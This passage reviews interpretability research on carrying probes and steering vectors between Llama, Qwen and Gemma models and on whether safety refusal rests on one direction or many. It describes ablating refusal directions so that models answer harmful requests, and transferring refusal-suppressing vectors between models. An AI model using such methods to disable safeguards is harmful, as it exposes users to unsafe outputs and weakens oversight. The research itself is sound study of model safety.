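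| Recognition | Push unknown names towards "known" and known names towards "unknown". | Declining changes by at least 20 points in the expected direction, and by more than with sentiment or any of 50 random directions |
| Default | Set the signals for known and unknown subjects to their neutral values. | If the model declines at least 70% of both kinds of name, it declines by default. If it answers at least 70% of both, it answers by default. Anything else is inconclusive. |
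| Swaps between families | Swap recognition signals between each pair of models, using new names. | The worst direction keeps at least 80% of the above-chance accuracy of swaps within a model, and swaps with a shuffled map stay near chance. |

A family that passes the recognition test has the central part of the default-refusal circuit if it also declines by default. If it answers by default, it shares only the recognition signal, even if every swap succeeds. If a model still answers questions about known names and declines those about unknown names after researchers silence the signal, they have probably missed part of it and can't determine the model's default from the test.

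## Does a probe or steering vector built in one model work in another?

A direction in Llama is a list of a few thousand numbers that has no meaning in Gemma, whose residual stream has a different width and its own arbitrary coordinates. To move activity or directions between the models, researchers use a transfer map, a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's. If a probe or steering vector still works after passing through the map, the two models must have something in common, but it is less clear what they share.

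### Fitting a map and carrying a direction across

Sadeghi and Becker use one of the simplest maps, a linear function plus a constant. To carry directions from model A to model B, they take four steps:

1. Run the same neutral texts through both models and record the vector at the last token, at one layer of each. They used 12,800 texts, made by taking 6,400 Wikipedia sentences both whole and cut in half.
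2. Find the matrix $M$ and constant $b$ that best predict B's vectors from A's, by minimising $\sum\|h_B-Mh_A-b\|^2+\alpha\|M\|^2$. The last term keeps the entries of $M$ small, so that the map doesn't fit noise.
3. Fit a separate map, $h_A\approx Nh_B+c$, in the opposite direction.
4. Compute a direction in A from labelled examples, such as true and false answers, and carry it into B.

The maps never see the labelled examples. Reading only the last token of each text also avoids having to align two tokenizers.

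A steering vector and a probe have to cross by different routes, even if they are the same vector in A. Steering adds a displacement $\delta$ to A's state, and the predicted state of B then moves by

$$\big(M(h_A+\delta)+b\big)-\big(Mh_A+b\big)=M\delta$$

So a steering vector goes through the forward map, and the constant cancels. A probe $w$ is different because it turns a state into a score, $w^{\top}h_A$. In B we only have $h_B$, so we have to estimate A's state with the reverse map before we can compute the score:

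$$w^{\top}h_A\approx w^{\top}(Nh_B+c)=(N^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B+w^{\top}c$$

To transfer a probe, we therefore multiply it by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant $w^{\top}c$ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change how the examples rank.

To see why this matters, suppose A's state has two coordinates, one for how familiar a name is and one for how formal the text is. B stores the *sum* of the two in its first coordinate and formality in its second:

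$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In A, we can use the vector $(1,0)$ both to read familiarity and to raise it. As a steering vector, it becomes $M(1,0)^{\top}=(1,0)$, which raises familiarity in B without changing formality. As a probe, it becomes $N^{\top}(1,0)^{\top}=(1,-1)$, because we have to subtract formality from B's first coordinate to recover familiarity.

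Suppose a familiar name in an informal text has the state $(3,2)$ in A, and a less familiar name in a formal text has the state $(1,5)$. In B these states are $(5,2)$ and $(6,5)$. The correctly converted probe gives scores of 3 and 1, as in A. If we had converted the probe as though it were a steering vector, it would have given 5 and 6 and ranked the less familiar name higher. The opposite mistake, steering B with the probe's direction $(1,-1)$, would raise familiarity by 2 and lower formality by 1.

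If the map is a pure rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so $N^{\top}=M$ and both routes give the same vector.

### First steps within families

The first studies mostly transferred directions between different sizes of one model. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that the internal states of models with the same tokenizer and training data are related by a linear map plus a constant. They hypothesize that each model represents its own projection of a universal set of features. If two models activate the same features with the same strength, each model's state is a linear function of the other's. They tested this by transferring steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones. In one example, a vector for dogs from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma made the 9-billion-parameter version continue an unrelated sentence with text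 about a dog-catcher and fleas.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, worked out the two routes described above. They trained the forward and reverse maps together and penalised them when a vector sent to the other model and back did not return to where it started. A probe trained on Pythia-70M worked about as well in Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M itself. Steering vectors that change the language of a response transferred between two sizes of Gemma 2, well for some languages and poorly for others.

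Chen and colleagues' maps lost a good deal of information when going from a smaller model to a larger one. When a computation started in Gemma 2 2B and finished in Gemma 2 9B, the prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone and 2.36 for the larger one. This is partly because a linear map can't produce more independent directions than its source has, so it can't reproduce anything the wider model represents outside the subspace those directions span.

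Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, hallucination and refusal between sizes of Llama 3. They fitted the map between models to the output vocabulary vectors of 100,000 tokens, without using any hidden states. This weakens successful transfer within a family as evidence of shared computation, because similar vocabularies may be enough to produce it.

According to Sadeghi and Becker, early work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used linear maps and autoencoders to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes and across families. But it didn't show whether probes or steering vectors transfer better. Chen and colleagues transferred both, but tested the probes on different pairs of models than the steering vectors.

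### Truthfulness and sentiment in three families

Sadeghi and Becker made that comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, carrying directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair in both directions. For steering, they used the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\Delta\mu$. For probing, they adjusted this difference for how much examples of the *same* class vary:

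$$w\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within classes, so the formula gives less weight to directions where that variation is large. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strong the adjustment is.

They scored a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. A useless probe gets 0.5. The share of performance that a carried probe keeps is

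$$\rho_{\text{probe}}=\frac{\text{AUROC of the carried probe}-0.5}{\text{AUROC of the receiver's own probe}-0.5}$$

If the receiving model's own probe scores 0.96 and the probe carried over from the other model scores 0.89, then subtracting the chance score of 0.5 from each gives a transferred share of $0.39/0.46\approx0.85$. For steering, the share is the effect of the carried vector divided by the effect of the receiving model's own vector at the same side-effect budget.

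| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Probes transferred to another model kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance, while transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and a share below 50% as weak. By those rules, the probe and the steering vector both transferred strongly in two cases, and only the probe did in one. The other nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering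 vector's share was between the two thresholds.

The 12 cases are weaker evidence than 12 independent cases would be, because they involve only three models. Each model is in four of the six pairs for each concept, so one unusual model can affect most of the table.

Gemma may be such a model. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma by the steering route, the probes almost entirely stopped working, with retained shares between −0.10 and 0.17. Steering vectors transferred out of Gemma by the probe route also had almost no effect. Between Llama and Qwen, using the wrong route usually weakened the transfer much less. A researcher who tried only the wrong route might have concluded that Gemma represents truthfulness in its own way, when the transfer failed because it used the wrong algebra.

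### Why reading may transfer better than steering

Some of the gap comes from AUROC's scale. AUROC can't exceed 1, and the receivers' own probes scored 0.96–0.98, where a large loss of separation barely changes the score. If the scores of the two classes are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.97 means that their averages lie about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Removing a third of that distance lowers AUROC only to about 0.90, so the probe keeps about 84% of its above-chance performance. When Sadeghi and Becker recalculated the shares using this distance, carried probes kept 65–79% and did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases instead of 11. The three exceptions all concerned sentiment.

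The maps may also account for some of it. They explained 48–70% of the variance in the receiver's activations on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A steering vector might therefore fail because the map translated it poorly, even if both models use the concept in the same way. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker say that their experiment can't show that a concept isn't shared.

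A real difference is also plausible, because a probe can use anything that goes along with the concept, while a steering vector has to change something that later layers respond to. Within each model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference of averages did. In Gemma, the difference of averages had an AUROC of just 0.60 for truthfulness, so it was almost useless as a probe, but it still steered the model. A stray component does no harm in a probe if the test examples barely vary along it, but in a steering vector it may disturb later layers and use up part of the side-effect budget.

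A vector carried over from another model can also steer well without resembling the receiving model's own vector. In both sentiment transfers into Gemma, the carried vector was nearly at right angles to Gemma's own or pointed slightly away from it (cosines of −0.02 and −0.17). It still had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's vector, so comparing the two by angle alone would have missed the transfer. Sadeghi and Becker think the carried vector works despite the mismatch because most of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

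### When the map is only a rotation

A linear map that can stretch some directions and shrink others has much more freedom to make two models match than a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. Murphy and Brostow tested how much of the transfer survives when the map must be a rotation, using 17 base language models in 56 ordered pairs from different families. Each of their vectors, described earlier, is the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce a particular word.

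They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. The procedure, orthogonal Procrustes, has an exact solution. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the centred word vectors of the two models, then

$$R=UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where }U\Sigma V^{\top}=Y^{\top}X$$

is the singular value decomposition. (The solution allows reflections as well as rotations. When the models have different widths, it acts only on the part of the space that it can match.)

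To test a carried vector, Murphy and Brostow added it to the receiver's activations and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 *other* words changed. They then compared this pattern of side effects with the pattern from the receiver's own vector for the same word. The table gives the average rank correlations:

| | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
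| Linear map between output vocabulary vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0.00 or below | 0.00 or below |

The rotation's correlation is about 92% of the linear map's in both columns. The rotation mainly failed to capture differences in scale between directions. When the team also corrected for how much each model's activations vary, the rotation almost matched the linear map.

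This is strong evidence that the transfer doesn't depend on a flexible map. The 92% compares two correlations, though, so it doesn't mean that the carried vector was 92% as strong as the native one. Those two quantities can be very different. In another experiment, Murphy and Brostow carried word vectors from language models into image classifiers trained without text. The rotation had 84% of the linear map's effect, but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector.

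In late layers, the rotation did only slightly better than the vocabulary baseline, a map that ignores the intermediate layers (0.72 against 0.68). The difference was much larger at 20–33% of the depth, where the rotation reached 0.85–0.86 and the baseline 0.44–0.48. Early and middle layers therefore give better evidence that different families learn similar structure beyond their vocabulary.

### Which layer corresponds to which?

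Both of these studies paired layers at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trains a map that learns the pairing. The paper covers all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer of the target model, the map takes a weighted average of *all* the source model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. It might build target layer 12 from 20% of source layer 9, 50% of layer 10 and 30% of layer 11. It then translates the result into the target's coordinates with a linear projection and a small non-linear network.

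The team trained the maps on about 1,000 conversations. In general, later layers matched later layers, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. Limiting the map to the single best source layer made it substantially worse at identifying which of the target's activations came from the same prompt. The pattern was less clear for pairs that included Gemma. When the two models had different depths, the bands also deviated from equal relative depth around the middle of the network.

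The bands suggest that a study which pairs one layer with one layer, as Sadeghi and Becker's did, could underestimate how well directions transfer. But we shouldn't infer from them that a computation in one layer of Llama is spread over several layers of Qwen. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers contain much the same information, and averaging several of them may just reduce noise.

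Sudakov and colleagues tested transfer in practice by lending one model's tools to another. To lend Qwen's probe to Llama, they mapped Llama's activations into Qwen's space and applied the probe there. The probes detected false answers to trivia questions, with these average AUROCs:

| Map | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned band of layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
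| Same relative depth, otherwise the same map | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Same relative depth, plain linear regression | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

All of these scores are above the floor of 0.5 but well below Sadeghi and Becker's. The gap may not reflect the quality of the maps, since detecting a model's own false answers could be harder than recognising a positive review. The right ceiling is the score of a probe trained directly on the borrowing model. In every column of the table, switching from plain regression to the richer map improved the score more than switching from fixed to learned layers.

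For steering, Sudakov and colleagues transferred vectors that suppress safety refusal from a source model to a target model. They mapped the target's activations into the source's space, applied the vector there, and mapped the resulting change back. On three sets of harmful requests, they compared the results with a floor of no steering and a ceiling of native steering. The learned map suppressed refusals more often than any other transfer method on all three sets, with relative depth second. The map is therefore useful for reusing tools, but less useful as evidence of a shared mechanism, because its non-linear part can turn one steering vector into a different change in activations for each prompt.

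### Can a flexible map create the match?

The most serious objection to treating transfer as evidence of a shared circuit is that a flexible enough map might connect two models that have nothing relevant in common. The map itself would then be responsible for the transfer. The usual references for this objection are *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) and *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025).

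The simplest form of the problem is overfitting. A linear map from 4,096 dimensions can perfectly fit the second model's activations on 4,000 texts, even if those activations are random numbers. Testing the map on new texts reveals this, so a careful study should catch it.

Correlations in the fitting data are harder to deal with. Suppose model A represents whether a name is long ($a=+1$) or short ($a=-1$) but has no signal for familiarity, while model B represents whether the name is familiar ($f=+1$) or not ($f=-1$). If every unfamiliar name in the data is long and every familiar one is short, the best map from A to B is $f=-a$. The difference between A's average activations for familiar and unfamiliar names is then a direction for short names. Mapped into B, it makes B treat an invented athlete as familiar and name a sport. The transfer works perfectly, even though A distinguishes famous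 athletes from invented ones only by the length of their names.

One reply is to fit the map on neutral text. If length and familiarity are uncorrelated there, the fitted slope is zero and nothing transfers. This is a good reason to keep the labelled examples out of the data used to fit the map, as Sadeghi and Becker did, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because ordinary text has correlations too. A correlation of −0.3 gives a slope of −0.3 if both signals vary equally. Researchers usually rescale a transferred vector to a standard length before using it, so a weak correlation can still produce a full-strength intervention.

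Another way to answer the objection is to restrict the map to a rotation, which can't strengthen a faint correlation by stretching one direction. Murphy and Brostow's results show that little is lost without stretching. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, a rotation transferred probes about as well as the linear map in 10 of 12 cases, all except the two sentiment probes transferred into Gemma. They didn't try steering with a rotation, so the objection is stronger against their steering results.

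*PRISM* (2026) restricts the map differently when transferring interventions from a smaller model to a larger sibling, fitting it only on benign inputs and only between the directions along which each model's activations vary most on those inputs. This makes a spurious match less likely, but it could also miss a real one. A "can't answer" feature that is rarely active on ordinary text would probably lie outside those directions, so its failure to transfer would not be evidence about whether the models share it.

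It also helps to test the map on concepts that weren't used to fit it, because a map that had only memorised its fitting words would fail on new ones. Murphy and Brostow did this with 300 test words. Their shuffled control is even more important, because a rotation fitted on mismatched words transferred nothing despite having as much freedom as the real one.

Such controls can also show that a high similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. Sadeghi and Becker randomly reassigned the labels in the source model, computed the difference of averages, and transferred the resulting vector to the receiving model. In some cases, these meaningless vectors had cosines as high as 0.66 with the receiving model's real vector. The properly labelled vectors did better than this control in 10 of 12 cases, all except the two sentiment transfers into Gemma. But a cosine of 0.6 reported without the control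 could easily come from features of the text that have nothing to do with the concept.

I think these controls largely answer the objection to the claim that models from different families represent some concepts along corresponding directions. The objection is still strong against results from maps that are non-linear, were fitted using the labelled examples, or were not compared with a shuffled control.

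### A shared direction can feed different circuits

Even perfect transfer is evidence only about a direction at one point in each model. It doesn't show which components write to that direction or how later layers use it. A transferred probe may read information that the second model never uses. Successful steering does show that the second model responds to the direction, but possibly through a different mechanism.

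Murphy and Brostow found that the side effects of a vector carried from one model to another correlated at 0.72–0.78 with those of the receiver's own vector. But when they pushed each of the two models along its own vector for the same word, the side effects in the two models correlated at only 0.44–0.45. A rotation can therefore find roughly the right direction in the receiver even though the two models respond rather differently to such a push.

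For the default-refusal circuit, the difficulty is worse, because both routes ignore constants. The steering route cancels $b$, and adding a constant to every probe score leaves AUROC unchanged. Consider again the two constructed models with opposite defaults, whose units have the activities $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ on two questions with stored answers and two without. A linear map with a constant connects them exactly:

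$$h_{\text{answer by default}}=1-h_{\text{decline by default}}$$

The map explains all the variance. It turns a steering vector that pushes the first model towards answering into one that does the same in the second, and a probe for stored answers works perfectly in both models. The transfer would get a perfect score on every measure in this section.

We can expose the difference by adding questions that give no signal either way, which leave both units at 0. No linear map fits all three kinds of question. If they are equally common, the best one is $h_{\text{answer by default}}=0.5-0.5\,h_{\text{decline by default}}$, which explains only a quarter of the variance. Yet the carried probe still separates stored answers from missing ones perfectly, and the carried push has its full effect after rescaling. So researchers who carry a recognition direction from Llama to Qwen should also check which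 questions the map gets wrong. If it fits questions about famous and invented people but fails on requests that name nobody, the two models may share the signal but differ in what they do when it is absent.

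## Is refusal one direction or many across model families?

The most widely tested claim about a mechanism that model families share concerns safety refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that each of 13 chat models has a direction that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. People often shorten this to "refusal is one direction", which can mean at least four things:

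1. Adding one direction to a model's activations is enough to make it refuse.
2. Removing one direction is enough to stop it refusing.
3. All of a model's refusals, whatever their reason, depend on the same direction.
4. Every model family has such a direction.

Some of these could be true and others false. For example, a model could have five directions that each make it refuse, or one direction that controls refusals of harmful requests but not of unanswerable ones. And even if every family had exactly one refusal direction, Llama's might not correspond to Qwen's. Checking whether they correspond takes a transfer map, like the one Sudakov and colleagues used.

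### The original evidence

Arditi and colleagues studied models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 series. In each model, they averaged the activations separately over harmful and harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate refusal direction.

In tests on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models normally refuse, reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers.

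Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, science and maths, so it did not simply break the models. Accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In Yi 34B, for example, it fell from 55.4% to 51.9%. Some TruthfulQA questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

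Llama 2 is a partial exception to the second claim. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 80% of 159 harmful requests from another benchmark when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but with only 23% when it had Meta's default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 63% and 4%. Qwen's default prompt made little difference. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested its wording doesn't fully explain the gap. Llama 2 may have another route to refusal that depends on such instructions.

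These tests can't show that the direction is unique. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions for each model and kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. They call the result an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by their effects instead of averaging activations. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal more likely and removing it ended refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

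They then looked for whole regions in which every direction qualifies. Given perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$, the cone between them contains every blend without negative weights:

$$\mathcal R_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone, and report working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they studied from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The number five is a poor basis for comparing families, because the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, so the count depends on how weak an effect one accepts. Larger Qwen models also seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

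A cone is strong evidence that no single direction is uniquely responsible for refusal. But it doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because many directions can act on one control. Suppose an invented model has two signals, one for how harmful a request is and one for how far the request exceeds the model's abilities. It refuses whenever their sum is above 5:

| Request | Signals (harm, inability) | Sum | Sum without the harm signal | Sum without the inability signal |
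|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 3) | 7: refuses | 3: answers | 4: answers |
| Impossible | (0, 6) | 6: refuses | 6: refuses | 0: answers |
| Ordinary | (0, 0) | 0: answers | 0: answers | 0: answers |

Adding 6 to either signal makes the model refuse the ordinary request, and removing either one makes it answer the harmful request. The two directions are perpendicular, yet each passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, as does every blend of the two. Adding a vector of length 6 along any blend raises the sum to at least 6, and removing any blend lowers the harmful request's sum to 4 or less. This model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though whether it refuses depends on a single sum.

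Wollschläger and colleagues recognise that perpendicular directions need not be independent. When they removed one direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore propose a stricter criterion, called representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if removing either leaves the other equally present at every layer $l$:

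$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{-\mu},\lambda\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{-\lambda},\mu\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $\tilde x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation with $\mu$ removed. Adding this criterion to the search produced several directions that barely affected one another but still influenced refusal, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together reduced refusals more than removing one. Removing several versions of the original direction, taken from different layers, gave no such further reduction.

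This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but joint removal was tested on only one small model. The search also used example responses that Wollschläger and colleagues had generated by intervening on the original type of direction, so all the new directions learned to reproduce similar behaviour. The two signals in the invented model would also pass as independent. Several separate signals may cause refusal and still feed into one decision.

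### Is it a refusal direction or a harm direction?

In the usual data, the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so a direction computed from them could track harm, refusal or both. Likewise, a test set of famous athletes and invented names can't separate familiarity from stored knowledge.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by the token positions where models encode them. Activations cluster by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model refuses at the formatting tokens that follow. Removing those formatting tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 100% to 85% in Llama-2 7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B.

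Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so that test alone doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" task in which steering along the two directions has opposite effects on the reply. This is causal evidence that the directions do different things. According to *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study that reviews this work, a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safeguards) has stopped it from refusing.

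Joad and colleagues compared two directions in Gemma 2 9B. The usual direction runs from benign requests that the model answered to harmful requests that it refused. The other runs from answered benign requests to benign requests that the model wrongly refused, so harm is less likely to explain the difference. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.10, so much of the usual "refusal direction" may reflect harm. However, the direction for benign refusals was less stable across samples, and its similarity to the usual direction rose to 0.39 on another dataset.

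Anthropic found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in preliminary work on two-option questions that included a statement of harmful intent. Turning down a single "refuse and redirect" feature at just one layer mostly restored the model's accuracy. Turning down the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not consistently restore it. Making the wrong answer look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but required steering at more layers, starting earlier. One explanation is that harm detection is spread over many features and layers, while the refusal signal that depends on it is more concentrated.

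The best position for reading a refusal direction varies between models, so researchers who compare families using the best position in each model could end up comparing Llama's harm signal with Gemma's refusal signal. Reading both signals in every model, at positions that play the same role, would avoid this.

### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

The studies above mostly examine refusals of harmful requests, so they provide little evidence on whether *all* refusals share a direction. Joad and colleagues tested this with 11 categories from four benchmarks. Seven concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. One of the seven comes from XSTest, a benchmark that also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four cover requests that treat the model as human, leave out necessary information, have no determinate answer, or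 require an ability the model lacks.

The study covers Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, but not every experiment includes all three:

| Measurement | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles between the 11 directions | Yes | No | No |
| Steering along each direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording of the steered refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusals left after removing a direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
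| Steering with SAE features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overlap of SAE features between categories | Yes | No | No |

In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' refusal directions was typically 0.4–0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions recomputed from different prompts in the same category had similarities of about 0.97–0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

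The floor is less obvious. Ten of the 11 directions subtract the same average over benign prompts, which makes them more alike. If two category averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the benign average $b$ were all perpendicular and equally long, the directions would still have a similarity of

$$\cos(m_1-b,\;m_2-b)=\frac{\|b\|^2}{\sqrt2\,\|b\|\cdot\sqrt2\,\|b\|}=\frac12$$

A similarity of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two categories have anything in common. The XSTest direction is more informative because it has its own benign prompts. Its similarity was 0.39 to 0.72 with the six other safety and policy directions, but only −0.06 to 0.24 with the remaining four. This supports the two groups that Joad and colleagues found by clustering.

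They steered each model along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering Gemma along any of the directions made it refuse at least 92% of both. Llama and Qwen gave similar results, except with the direction for incomplete requests. With that direction, Llama refused only 65% of harmful requests and 70% of benign ones, and steering had almost no effect on Qwen (50% and 47%).

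Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions work like one control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. But when a model refuses almost everything, its directions can hardly differ. Their measurements on Gemma at lower strengths are a better test:

| Direction and strength in Gemma | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
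|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes, 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as human, 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as human, 60 | 100% | 66% |

The two directions have different effects at equal strength, but doubling the strength of the weaker one produces nearly the same trade-off as the stronger one. The directions for indeterminate and unsupported requests show a similar pattern. The Gemma results are therefore still consistent with a single control, if some directions affect it more than others at the same strength. Small differences deserve little weight because the reported baselines are not always consistent. For unsteered Llama, one table lists refusal rates of 44% and 26% instead of the 50% that the design implies.

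**Wording.** The directions differed more in *how* they made the models refuse. For each direction, a language model sorted the steered responses to 25 harmful requests by the reason they gave. The table shows the most common reason and its share:

| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
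| Indeterminate requests | Inability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Inability (80%) |
| Unsupported requests | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Seven safety and policy categories | Safety (56–100%) | Safety (68–92%) | Safety (96–100%) |

The invented model with two signals could behave like this. Adding to either signal makes it refuse, but a later layer that reads the signals separately could lead it to give a different reason in each case. Llama fits this explanation less well than Gemma, because three of Llama's four non-safety directions had no majority reason.

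Joad and colleagues also checked whether the wording of steered refusals depends on the topic of the prompts used to compute a direction. They rewrote prompts for Gemma to keep the topic but call for another kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of steered refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the count by at most seven, which could be noise.

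### What remains after removing a direction

To test whether other refusals depend on the direction for safety, Joad and colleagues removed a single safety-derived direction and counted the refusals that remained on 47 requests per category:

| Category | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Indeterminate | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
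| Unsupported | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot benchmark) | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| XSTest | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Five other safety and policy categories | 0–0.11 | 0.02–0.15 | 0–0.11 |

In Gemma, between a third and a half of the non-safety refusals remained, while most safety refusals disappeared. Joad and colleagues summarise residual refusal as roughly 0.3–0.5 across all three models, but the figures for incomplete requests in Llama and Qwen are lower than that. Llama also kept 43% of its refusals in one safety category and 30% in another, so its safety refusals are less clearly distinct from its other refusals.

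The comparison between families is also uneven because the team chose the requests based on what Gemma refused. A low refusal rate for Llama after the intervention could mean that removing the direction stopped its refusals, or that Llama would have answered those requests anyway. But if a model still refuses 40% of requests after the intervention, those refusals don't need the direction.

Joad and colleagues tried all 11 category directions and several others on a common pool of requests. The most effective direction for each model left about 59% of the non-safety refusals in Gemma, 40% in Llama and 19% in Qwen. A single direction therefore controls refusal most fully in Qwen and least fully in Gemma.

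A direction's failure on this test is not enough to infer a separate mechanism. In Gemma, the direction for one safety category removed only 2.5% of safety and policy refusals, but another direction computed from the same benchmark removed 96%. The first direction evidently missed something, even though it steered the model strongly.

The evidence for a component that all refusals share is also weaker than it looks. In the main results, a direction computed from an even mixture of all 11 categories is reported to remove 70–87% of refusals, depending on the model. But the appendix lists those figures under directions built in other ways. The two versions of the evenly mixed direction listed there removed only 27–46% on average.

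### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues explain the single control by a core of SAE features that all kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to one topic or style. In Gemma, they ranked features for each category of refusal by how much more often each feature fired on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories.

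This overlap may be partly an artifact of how the features were ranked. All 11 lists together contain only about 1,200 of the SAE's 16,384 features. Few features fire on any one token, so many of the 1,000 places may have gone to features that fired in neither group and tied at zero. If the ranking broke those ties in the same order every time, the lists would overlap whatever the prompts were. Repeating the ranking with shuffled labels would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

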